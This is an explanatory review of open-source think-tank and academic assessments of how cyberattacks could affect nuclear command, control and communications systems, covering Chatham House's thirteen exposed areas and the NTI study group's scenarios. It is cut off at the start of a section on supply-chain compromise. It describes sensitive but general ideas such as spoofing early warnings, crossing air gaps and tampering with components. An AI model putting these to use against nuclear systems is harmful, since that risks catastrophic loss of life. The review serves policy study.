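# Think-tank and academic assessments of the cyber vulnerability of nuclear command systems

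## What nuclear command systems do and where a cyberattack could matter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs such a system. Since the mid-2010s, a fairly small group of researchers has tried to judge from open sources how much harm a cyberattack could do to these systems. Most of them work at Chatham House, a think tank in London, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, or the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and a few are university scholars. They try to assess cyber exposure, meaning the ways someone could reach, deceive or disable a system through its digital parts, whether or not anyone has done so.

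Public accounts of NC3 focus heavily on the United States, which publishes far more about its system than other nuclear states do. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, telephone lines and radio links. The armed services added them over decades in separate programmes, and nobody designed the system as a whole. Much of the equipment is old, and the Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and replacement to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The replacements bring their own exposure to cyberattack because they depend more on digital services and internet-like networks.

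Nuclear command systems must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without that order. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2019), like several other writers, points out that these demands conflict. Weapons kept ready to fire at a moment's notice are easier to fire by mistake, while heavily safeguarded weapons are easier for an enemy to destroy or disable before anyone can use them. A cyberattack could increase the risk that weapons fire without an order or that they fail when ordered to fire.

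### The warning

A long-range missile fired at the United States from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would happen after a launch from Russia. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and pass the data to ground stations. The stations would send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the American nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. About ten minutes after launch, the missile could be picked up in flight by five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The satellites, radars and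 supporting computers make up the early-warning system.

These sensors can report an attack that is not happening, or fail to report one that is. False warnings have occurred without a cyberattack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American screens show incoming missiles, and in 1983 the Soviet system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missiles. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer 2018), the NTI's main report on the subject, treats both incidents as signs of what a deliberate attack might achieve. They are good evidence that a false warning can travel far up the chain of command before somebody catches it, but not that an outsider could plant one.

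Spoofing means deliberately feeding a system false information that appears to come from a genuine source. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a Chatham House paper (Unal and Lewis, 2018), distinguishes it from jamming, which blocks a channel, and from data manipulation, which alters the information that missile systems and their operators receive. Operators usually notice a blocked channel, so jamming is easier to detect than a convincing false message.

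Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say in a footnote that a state is more likely to blind an early-warning system to hide its incoming missiles than to fake an attack. They think a faked attack would more plausibly come from a non-state group or a third country hoping to set two others against each other. Lindsay doubts that non-state groups could do much of this, given the reconnaissance, specialist knowledge and rehearsal it would require.

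### Two sensors and a shared fault

The main protection against a false warning is dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellite and radar, must confirm an attack warning. The sensors should work on different physical principles, so that the same thing is unlikely to cause a false reading in both. Sunlight on a cloud can produce an infrared signal like a rocket plume's, but radar will not detect a missile there.

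Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection the rule gives. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 periods of some fixed length. If the sensors err independently, the chance that both give a false alarm in the same period is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance, in each period, that a single compromise makes both sensors appear to report the same attack. The chance of a joint false alarm rises to almost exactly 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000, or 101 in a million. The possible compromise makes joint false alarms about a hundred times as likely without changing either sensor's own error rate.

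Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single fault or compromise defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Halving each sensor's own false-alarm rate would lower the joint figure only from 101 in a million to a little over 100. Adding a third sensor would do no better if the compromise reached it too. To reduce the risk substantially, engineers would have to work on whatever the sensors share. Even a shared compromise as rare as one in a million would double the original risk.

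Real warning systems have shared components. In the United States, a single system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, collates the satellite and radar data, which reaches it over communication links that an attacker might interfere with. For this reason, Unal and Lewis call dual phenomenology, the use of two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, "not infallible." But warning officers also attach a level of confidence to what they see and compare it with other intelligence, and most of them would find a sudden attack in a calm period odd. It would seem less odd in the middle of a crisis, which is why timing matters so much in the studies.

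Confirmation also takes time. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle describes a looser process, in which the president might hear of a possible attack minutes after launch and could decide to fire before the radars had reported. Perhaps the first account describes the rule and the second describes what officers would do under pressure. A president who acts before the radars report is relying on one kind of sensor, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

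### The decision

Once the warning officers take a threat seriously, they open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. If an unexpected attack looked massive, they would probably connect the president immediately. Only the president can order nuclear use, and nobody else has to agree. Advisers describe the attack and the options, many of which are already set out in a book that a military aide carries. The Congressional Research Service's note on the authority to launch nuclear forces reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb this information and choose.

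The pressure comes from launch on warning, a posture that allows missiles to be fired on warning of an attack, before the attack lands. Missiles in fixed silos may not survive unless they are launched first. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not fire so quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president is already free to wait, since submarines would probably survive and bombers can leave their bases early, and that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This reply is fairly strong for ordinary malfunctions, which tend to look like malfunctions, but weaker for spoofing, which aims to produce a signal that looks unambiguous.

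A cut communications link can also do damage here. The president may be unable to reach a key adviser, the commander who could report that the radars show nothing, or a foreign counterpart who could deny that any missile is on its way. Losing one of these contacts would not cause a launch, but it would remove a chance to stop one.

### The order and the weapon

Launch crews have to verify a president's order before acting on it. The president reads out a code from a card known as the biscuit, which only confirms the president's identity. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which might take a minute to send. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes.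 On a submarine, launching reportedly takes four people, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Each squadron of 50 silo missiles has five crews of two officers. Bomber crews receive their orders by radio and carry cruise missiles or bombs.

A forger would have to imitate this message, codes included, and get it past several trained people. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rate a forged order as less credible than their other cases, though they think the risk may grow. To block a genuine order, an attacker would have to cut many communication routes. The United States can send orders by landline, by satellite, by very-low-frequency radio to submerged submarines, and from aircraft that serve as command posts. One type of these aircraft can launch the silo missiles itself. Partial failures do happen, as in 2010, when a hardware fault cut contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming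 for about 45 minutes.

Many of these routes also carry ordinary military traffic. Analysts use the term "entanglement" for the sharing of sensors, links, bases or weapons between nuclear and conventional missions, which means that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Governments share equipment to save money and to run fewer systems, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that some may also hope sharing will deter attacks on it. A state that disables an enemy's communications satellite to win a conventional battle may appear to that enemy to be preparing for a nuclear strike.

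Finally, a genuine order can reach a weapon that no longer works as intended. One cause is supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with hardware or software before it is installed. The usual defence for a sensitive computer is an air gap, the physical separation of the computer from the internet and other networks. It keeps out intruders who come in over a network, but it doesn't protect against a component that was tampered with before installation. Air gaps can also be incomplete. Unal and Lewis note that a submarine may be cut off from other networks at sea and still be open to a breach during maintenance in dock.

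### Three different dangers

These failures lead to three outcomes that the literature sometimes runs together.

Unauthorised launch is the use of a weapon without an order from anyone entitled to give one. A forged order or a theft could lead to it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer imagine a cyberattack that switches off the security systems at a base while thieves take a weapon. Locks, codes and the rule that two people must act together are meant to prevent unauthorised use.

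In a mistaken launch, a false warning leads the rightful leader to give a genuine order. The codes are correct and the crews carry out the order, so safeguards against impostors can't prevent the launch. Better warning and more time to decide would help.

Leaders can lose confidence in their deterrent without any weapon being launched. If they suspect that an enemy has tampered with their weapons or can block their orders, they may doubt that they could retaliate, and the enemy may come to doubt it too. A false but believable claim to have planted malicious code might be enough to cause this doubt. Missed warnings, cut communication links and components that have been tampered with all add to it. This loss of confidence affects strategic stability, a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. Lindsay warns that the term's meaning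 is contested, and uses it more narrowly for the added risk that a nuclear war starts or a war grows more intense.

Terminology varies between authors. Unal and Lewis use "inadvertent" for launches that result from false information, which this section calls mistaken launches. Lindsay uses "accidental launch" for one set off by a technical fault, with no deliberate decision by either side, which is closer to an unauthorised launch. The distinction between mistaken and unauthorised launches matters in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other, or may make it worse. Longer decision times reduce the risk of a mistaken launch but don't help with a stolen bomb. Extra locks make a stolen bomb less useful to the thief, but they also add a part that could fail when a launch order is genuine.

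### The studies

None of the authors who have tried to assess these dangers had access to classified systems. They worked from official documents, press reports, published research and, in the NTI's case, the advice of former officials and military leaders. The two best-known reports, both from 2018, rest mostly on American evidence, and their authors say so. The main studies, by date, are these:

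- 2017: a chapter on cyber threats by the two Chatham House authors, in a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research volume on nuclear risks, and "Thermonuclear Cyberwar", a journal article by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay.
- January 2018: the Chatham House paper by Unal and Lewis.
- September 2018: the report of the NTI's study group, by Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer.
- June 2019: the essay by Lindsay on the ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation.
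- 2020s: SIPRI's studies of cyber incidents and of escalation across domains.

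## Chatham House's 2018 study of thirteen exposed areas

The Chatham House paper of January 2018 expanded a chapter that Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal had written for *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), edited by Borrie, Caughley and Wan. Lewis, a nuclear physicist, had directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and Unal, a nuclear policy specialist, had worked at NATO. They also drew on a meeting of specialists in nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence that Chatham House held in July 2017.

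Both versions list the same thirteen areas in which a nuclear weapons system could be open to cyberattack. In each area, digital data enters, leaves or moves through the system, and an intruder or a false reading could get in. The list extends well beyond NC3 to include the laboratories that design the weapons and the transport that moves them.

### The thirteen areas

The authors give a plain list, without ranking the areas or saying much about each. Sorted by function, the areas fall into four groups.

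| Function | Areas on the list |
|---|---|
| Carrying orders and messages | Links between command centres; links from command stations to launch platforms and missiles; links between allied command centres |
| Fixing position and aiming | Targeting data loaded before launch; live targeting data from satellites, including navigation and timing; live targeting data from ground stations; live weather data; position data for launch platforms such as submarines |
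| Reporting and interpreting | Centres that gather and interpret intelligence; telemetry, the readings that a missile sends back in flight |
| Building, moving and guarding | Laboratories and assembly plants; transport; robotic and autonomous systems at strategic sites |

The message links carry orders from the leadership and reports back to it. Unal and Lewis think the links between allies are especially hard to protect, because NATO's members (29 at the time) differ in how seriously they take the problem and how they handle security.

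The aiming data determine a missile's course. A submarine moves, so its missiles need an accurate starting position, and weather affects their flight. Much of this information comes from satellites or passes through them. In 2016 a software error on the ground led 15 GPS satellites to broadcast times that were wrong by 13 microseconds, and telecommunications systems suffered thousands of errors over 12 hours. The 2017 chapter cites this as a sign of how far a single fault can spread. The incident is weaker evidence about missiles, since Trident's guidance, according to a footnote in the chapter, is self-contained apart from some recent satellite-navigation features. Afina, Inverarity and Unal write in a later Chatham House paper, *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (2020), that Britain does not rely on GPS to launch its Tridents.

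Telemetry and intelligence let people check what is happening. In 2016 an unarmed British Trident missile reportedly flew several thousand miles off course in a test near Florida. Afina and colleagues report that the problem seems to have involved telemetry data and not the missile itself, and they don't treat it as an attack. Someone who corrupted the work of the intelligence centres would weaken one of the checks that warning officers have on a false alarm.

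An intruder might steal a design or tamper with a part in the laboratories, in the assembly plants or during transport, long before any crisis. The robotic systems were mostly a future concern in 2017, though according to the study Russia was already testing robots to guard its strategic forces.

The list does not name early-warning satellites and radars, which Unal and Lewis discuss separately in a section on command and control. They say that fixed radars are open to manipulation and that satellites are even more exposed. The omission is odd, since a false warning is the clearest route to a mistaken launch. Five of the thirteen areas concern where a missile is and where it is going. A failure there would more probably cause a missile to miss, or leaders to lose trust in their missiles, than start a nuclear war by mistake.

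### Judging risk without probabilities

Engineers usually estimate a risk by combining an event's likelihood with the harm it would do, an approach that is often useful for ordinary accidents. Reza Lahidji, an economist who contributed another chapter to the volume edited by Borrie and colleagues, explains that American authorities set probabilistic safety targets for both nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants, although experience has shown these targets can fall short. The risk of cyberattack is harder to estimate this way. There is no public record of how often anyone has tried to break into a nuclear weapons system, and an attacker, unlike a worn-out part, can look for the weakest point and try again elsewhere.

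Unal and Lewis therefore propose an assessment in words rather than numbers. An assessor would look at threats (who might attack, and with what ability), vulnerabilities (where the system is open to attack) and consequences (what would follow), and would describe different levels of threat and areas of vulnerability. They call this a new approach.

They rank other states as the main threat, followed by criminals, terrorist groups and individual hackers, and they worry that criminals and hackers increasingly work together. Their estimate of how much skill an attack needs varies. The 2017 chapter says that cyber technologies are within reach of most states and of non-state groups, and warns that small groups could now mount high-impact attacks. In *Cyber Armageddon*, an article for the Chatham House magazine, Unal (2018) wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would need "extraordinary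 state-level capabilities". The second view fits better with what Afina and colleagues say about the money, expertise and time such an operation would take. Both statements can be true if the first is about disrupting a satellite and the second about getting inside a closed weapons network, but the authors never make that distinction.

The study's worst case is an inadvertent launch or detonation. The less severe consequences are disruption to defence companies, economic and reputational losses, and damage to alliances, since a country under another's nuclear protection might lose confidence in it.

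The paper describes this method but doesn't apply it. Unal and Lewis say in their conclusion that they treat all the routes of attack equally because any one of them could compromise a whole system, and they ask for a later study to set out the level of threat for each. Their reason is not very convincing. Even if a false weather reading and a false launch order could each do serious damage, they are unlikely to be equally easy to produce or equally harmful, and a defence ministry with a limited budget has to know which to deal with first. Afina and colleagues accept this when they write that NATO cannot defend all its assets and must set priorities.

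The 2018 paper also returns to probability, calling the likelihood of attempted attacks on nuclear weapons systems "relatively high and increasing", but it gives no figures to support this. The judgement may well be right, given how often intruders target defence companies. But it concerns attempts, and a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of how likely attacks are to succeed.

### Why the authors distrust air gaps

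Unal and Lewis think nuclear establishments trust air gaps too much. Maintenance and data from outside are both weak points. The 2017 chapter describes submarines as linked to the outside by various signals and notes that they take in data on water temperature and salinity, which affect how well they can hide.

The study's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It reached their control system, which had no internet connection, on a portable drive. The study also describes two laboratory demonstrations, from 2014 and 2016, in which researchers communicated with isolated computers or extracted data from them without a network connection. It cites a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, for an American finding that Minuteman missile silos had potential weaknesses linked to the internet.

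These examples don't all support the same claim. Stuxnet is good evidence that a determined attacker can cross an air gap and damage machinery, though that machinery was in an industrial plant, not a weapon. Getting data out of a computer is spying, and doesn't show that an attacker could make a missile launch or fail. If the Minuteman finding is correct, the silos were not fully isolated in the first place, which is a different weakness from an air gap that an attacker crosses.

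The authors' position also changed over time. In 2017 they accepted that air gaps, together with technical defences and rigorous training, might be enough to prevent serious harm. In 2018 they wrote that it was necessary to stop relying on air gaps and to build in layers of security. In 2020 Unal, writing with Afina and another new co-author, took a milder view. They said that networks isolated at the design stage rarely stay isolated for life, but that access limits and screening can still stop an intrusion, and that plugging an infected drive into a system does not necessarily compromise it. The 2020 position is the easiest to defend on this evidence. An air gap makes an attack harder and slower, but a government is mistaken to treat it as a reason to do without other defences.

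### Suppliers and contractors

Private companies do much of the work of developing and managing American and British nuclear weapons. Unal and Lewis call their supply chains "a relatively ungoverned space", though they acknowledge that the United States at least has a strategy for them.

The study identifies several weaknesses in the supply chain. Most countries buy their computer chips on the world market, which gives outsiders a chance to tamper with them. Companies often keep a way into their own software for repairs, and an intruder may find it. Contracts specify components and software long before delivery, so these may be obsolete or compromised by the time they enter service. Critics made this complaint about the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, whose control room reportedly ran a version of Windows XP, which dates from 2001. The Ministry of Defence replied that its systems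 were up to date. The 2017 chapter adds that large contractors with strict vetting may pass work to smaller firms that lack it.

The study cites as evidence intrusions at General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin in 2010 and 2011, and the theft of military information from Boeing. It also notes that debris from a rocket North Korea launched in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea, and concludes that the North Korean programme is open to infiltration through its suppliers. Foreign parts do create an opportunity to tamper, but the debris does not show that anyone did. The company cases, as the study describes them, also do not show that an intruder altered a component bound for a nuclear weapon.

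After the paper came out, the Pentagon's inspector general published stronger evidence in two 2018 audits of the security of technical information on missile defence, one of them covering seven contractor sites. Afina and colleagues report that contractors did not always require more than a password to log in, that some did not fix known weaknesses on classified networks, and that officials had left one flaw unfixed since its discovery in 1990. The audits covered missile defence, not nuclear command, but the auditors had access to the sites, which no think tank has had. Afina and colleagues find it encouraging that the United States looks for such faults and publishes some of them, and they suggest that the results should raise questions about nuclear-armed states that don't.

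Secrecy makes all this difficult to judge. Companies say little about intrusions because they fear for their share price, reputation and legal position. Unal and Lewis want defence contractors to have a duty to report intrusions to governments. They also point out that governments have their own reason to keep quiet. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can warn the manufacturer or save the flaw for operations against other states, but saving it leaves its own country's systems exposed too.

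### Not knowing in peacetime

Unal and Lewis argue that the cyber threat to nuclear weapons begins in peacetime, although most warnings about it concern a crisis. A state can place malicious code in a rival's system and leave it inactive until a later event, such as the arrival of a launch order. The victim might discover the code within days, after years, or never. A government that has found no such code therefore can't conclude that its systems are free of it, and has to settle its nuclear doctrine without knowing whether its weapons would work.

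A search that finds no planted code may settle little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has planted code in its missile force, and that its inspectors would find such code half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. If the code is so well hidden that they would find it one time in ten, it falls only to about 9 per cent. Better inspection makes a clean result more reassuring, but the government can't be sure how good its inspectors are at finding code that nobody has seen.

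Lewis and Unal extended the argument in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019), a short commentary published after the United States reportedly used cyberattacks to stop Iran launching missiles. They observe that a country whose missile fails may never learn whether the cause was a design flaw, an ordinary malfunction or sabotage. They add that the reported American operations against North Korean missiles may have been a bluff, but would shake confidence either way. A government that feared sabotage might fire early in a conflict, before it lost the ability to do so.

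The 2018 paper describes a different danger, in which an attacker has secretly disabled a weapon and its owner doesn't know. Both sides then go into a crisis feeling strong, and both may take more risks. In the other account, the danger is that the victim suspects too much. Both accounts are plausible, but they call for different responses, because telling a rival that its systems are vulnerable would reduce its overconfidence and increase its fear. Researchers still disagree about which matters more. The introduction to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the field's assumptions about when cyber operations cause instability as contradictory.

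Doubt can also be useful. The 2017 chapter ends with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided during the false alarm of 1983 that he could not trust the computers, and the authors say he was right. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who wrote the preceding chapter, argues that a more capable early-warning system may be more dangerous in a false alarm because its operators have less reason to question it. A commander who doubts a warning is likely to wait, while one who doubts that the missiles will still work next week may feel pressure to hurry. The authors tend to treat loss of trust as a single problem, and it would help to distinguish these two kinds of doubt.

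### Eighteen scenarios or seventy-two

Unal and Lewis ask governments to work through possible attacks in advance. They reason that because nine countries have nuclear weapons, there are "at a minimum, 18 scenarios involving two actors, an aggressor and a defender". They want studies of how likely each scenario is and whether the defender's nuclear forces would survive it.

The figure of 18 counts each of the nine countries once as an attacker and once as a defender. But a scenario with two actors involves a pair, and any of the nine could attack any of the other eight, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 pairs. The order matters because an Indian attack on Pakistan's systems is a different case from a Pakistani attack on India's. The sentence is still correct because it includes the words "at a minimum", but 18 is only a quarter of the number of possible pairs.

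The 18 could be read more generously as nine studies of what each country can do as an attacker and nine of where each is exposed as a defender. In the paper's terms, those studies would cover much of the threat and most of the vulnerability. They would leave out whatever depends on the particular pair of countries: whether the attacker has a motive, how long a missile takes to fly between them, and what the victim would believe during a crisis. Most of the consequences depend on these factors.

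The nine nuclear-armed states form 72 pairs of attacker and target, but not every pair needs a full study. A British attack on France's nuclear forces, for example, is not a pressing concern. Removing every pair among the United States, Britain and France still leaves 66. Each of the original 72 pairs could involve any of the thirteen areas, which makes 936 combinations. There are also 504 (9 × 8 × 7) possible arrangements in which one nuclear-armed state tries to make a second believe that a third is attacking it. None of these counts includes terrorists or states without nuclear weapons. Pairs also overlap. The study describes the British and American systems as highly integrated, so an attack on one might well affect the other.

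Someone therefore has to choose which cases to study, and choosing well requires a basic account of each country's system. The 2018 paper doesn't provide this. A footnote lists three examples: an improper launch in Pakistan, a compromised launch between China and North Korea, and North Korean interference with American launch messages. The paper doesn't develop any of them, and the first doesn't name a second country.

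### The nine-country study that has not appeared

In a footnote, Unal and Lewis say that their section on command and control relies on American evidence because that is what is available, and that a future study of all nuclear-armed states would complement it. They also suggest interviewing current and former officials about how far those officials trusted their systems when making decisions, though they don't expect governments to volunteer much information.

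Chatham House does not appear to have published such a study since. The closest is the NATO paper of July 2020, in which Afina and colleagues describe the nuclear command arrangements of the United States, Britain and France. It does not cover those of Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. They warn that most open information on even the three countries covered dates from the Cold War, and that they could not verify all of it officially. To compensate, they talked to officials and experts in private meetings. They also concede that civil society may exaggerate the danger while governments understate it, which the 2018 paper does not acknowledge.

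Lewis and Unal have since left Chatham House, which may partly explain why the larger study never appeared. UNIDIR, which published their original chapter, returned to the subject with *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* by Wan, Kastelic and Krabill (2021).

In 2025 and 2026 Chatham House wrote a good deal about cyberattacks, but mostly on subjects related to nuclear command systems rather than the systems themselves. A Chatham House comment (2025) discussed Britain's new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, when the defence secretary was reporting more than 90,000 lower-level cyberattacks on military networks in two years. Another analysis covered civil nuclear power. According to Salisbury CND's *The nuclear industry is weak on cyber security* (2026), a post by a local branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Chatham House described that industry as "playing catch-up" and cited the Sellafield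 site, whose operator pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges over security failings.

The institute's more recent pieces are about AI and general cybersecurity. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) urges middle powers to work together on defence. Hakmeh (2026), in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, argues that AI has made attacks easier to start but that most still exploit old, familiar weaknesses, much like the flaw Pentagon auditors found still open after 28 years. In December 2026, Wade discussed the security of widely used encryption in *Quantum poses the next big cybersecurity threat*. This also matters for nuclear command, because launch orders are encrypted, but how much it matters depends on which systems each country uses, and for most of the nine nuclear-armed states that is not public.

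## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study group and its four scenarios

Eight months after the Chatham House paper, the NTI published a report by Page Stoutland, a chemist who had held posts at two American weapons laboratories, and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer, a lawyer who ran the NTI's projects on American nuclear policy. While Unal and Lewis had listed the places where someone could attack a nuclear weapons system, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worked from four short scenarios for such an attack and asked whether each could happen.

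### How the group worked

The NTI's study group, convened in 2016, met twice. In September 2016 the members agreed that the cyber threat was a real concern and began to identify the most important systems and attacks. In June 2017 they analysed the four scenarios, which represented the threats with the worst consequences. The two authors drafted the report, and the members commented on it but did not have to endorse it.

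The study group's published list has 33 names. Its three co-chairs were Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary; Sam Nunn, a former senator; and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. Other members included General Eugene Habiger, who had commanded the American nuclear forces; Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary; and scholars such as Scott Sagan and James Acton. Few outside researchers could match the group's inside knowledge of American nuclear command. The group was less independent of the NTI than its size suggests, since 13 members worked for the organisation, advised it or had led it, and both authors belonged to the group. Three members came from Britain, and none came from nuclear-armed states other than Britain and the United States.

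Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call all four scenarios plausible, but they report no votes or probabilities and don't say what would have made a scenario implausible. After each one, they ask "Could it happen?" Their answers become less certain from the first scenario to the last, though they don't comment on this.

| Scenario | Main precedents | Likely attacker | Could it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
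| False warning in a crisis | False alarms of 1980 and 1983 | A non-state group or third country | "Absolutely" |
| Severed communications | Lost contact with missiles in 2010; disruption at civilian power companies | Not named | Plausible |
| Malicious code in components | Warnings about defence suppliers; reports of footholds in infrastructure | Not named | Unsafe to assume otherwise |
| Theft with cyber help | Coup attempt in Turkey in 2016 | Not named | A matter of concern |

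### A false warning in a crisis

In one scenario, tension with Russia is as high as at any time since the Cold War, and NORAD's screens show many incoming missiles in the middle of the night. The president and the military aides know that someone may have faked the warning, but they have only minutes and can't check. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that someone could produce such a warning by tampering with the infrared sensors before installation or by feeding false alerts into the computers that carry warnings to the command posts.

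Their American precedent is the chip fault of June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Armed Services Committee and explained how it worked in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip in the equipment that assembled them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

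At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. The alert lasted 33 minutes. On 6 June, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

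The officers on duty had good reasons to distrust what they saw. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a secret memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains that the same boards also displayed the satellite and radar readings, which showed nothing. NORAD's own screen showed no attack throughout because its data came by another route. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers had no sensible pattern and differed between command posts.

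Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer make the episode sound closer to disaster than it was. They write that the error came to light in the "minutes remaining before the president would have had to order a retaliatory strike". But the president joined only at the last of three levels of emergency conference, and nobody had ever convened one at that level. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Officials had a motive to play the incident down, and Brown wanted to fix the fault with little publicity. In private, though, he said bluntly that he now trusted the computers less, and he still believed that the safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information.

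An incident seven months earlier would have been a better example, because it involved data that imitated an attack and so was much more like spoofing than the chip fault was. On 9 November 1979 someone accidentally introduced simulated attack data into NORAD's live computer system, which then reported a mass raid. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone Carter when word came that the alarm was false. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite the archive's collection but use only the chip fault.

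*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause of the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union had just brought a set of early-warning satellites into service. They viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle to reduce background light. Near the autumn equinox, one satellite, the sun and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The system reported one launch, then others, for a total of five.

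Stanislav Petrov, the officer responsible for checking the satellite warnings, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. It is hard to say how much depended on him, because several levels of command stood between his bunker and the Soviet leadership, and Forden and colleagues find it unclear how a launch would have been authorised that night. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that it could always see the missile fields from a second angle.

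### Whether accidents show that an attack would work

Time described another memo to Carter, in which Brown wrote that the warning system would occasionally produce misleading indications but that there was no chance of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. The record was good, but it didn't justify the claim of "no chance". Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. None led to a conference with the president.

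If each of the 147 possible threats had an independent 2 per cent chance of reaching the president, the probability that none would do so would be 0.98 to the power of 147, or about 5 per cent. The absence of any such case therefore rules out a failure rate well above 2 per cent, but not one of 1 per cent.

Officers recognized the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 because the reported missiles had supposedly already landed, were too few for a real attack, or appeared in different numbers at two command posts. Someone faking an attack would try to avoid these mistakes, so the officers' success in spotting accidental errors is weak evidence that they would spot a careful forgery.

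A faulty chip, however, is already inside the system, while an attacker would first have to get in and then make satellites and radars show the same false picture at several command posts, preferably during a crisis. Neither accident shows that anyone could do this, so it is fair to call the scenario "plausible", but "absolutely" is too strong.

After 3 June, technicians installed software to block the false numbers, but it didn't work on 6 June. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. These changes made the same accident less likely, but they weren't designed to stop an intruder.

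The crews had coped with false data when no attack was under way. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data, a question that is still relevant.

### Severed communications

This time the doubtful warning appears in Russia. During a political crisis, Russian commanders see what looks like an unlikely American launch. They know that hackers have tried to get into their systems in recent months. They try to ask their American counterparts whether the launch is real, but the communication lines are down.

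Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe other versions, in which an attack cuts political leaders off from the military, or launch crews from their weapons. At the start of a conventional war, an attack might also take down satellite links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They say a misunderstanding that a conversation could have cleared up might then lead to a launch, or leaders might stop believing they could order retaliation.

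The report's precedents are civilian, except for the hardware fault that cut contact with 50 American missiles in 2010. In 2015 attackers struck Ukraine's power grid and blocked the power company's telephone lines, so customers couldn't get information about the blackout. In 2003 Slammer, a self-spreading program that clogs networks, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down a safety display for five hours. The report also mentions satellite jamming.

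The Ukrainian case is better evidence than a broken chip because it was deliberate. But a company's customer lines are far easier to block than a launch order, which can reach the crews by many routes. The version in which the two sides' commanders cannot contact each other is more convincing, because rival governments have fewer ways to communicate. It requires a false warning and a communications failure at the same time, which would be an unlikely coincidence, though a single attacker might arrange both.

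### Malicious code inserted through the supply chain

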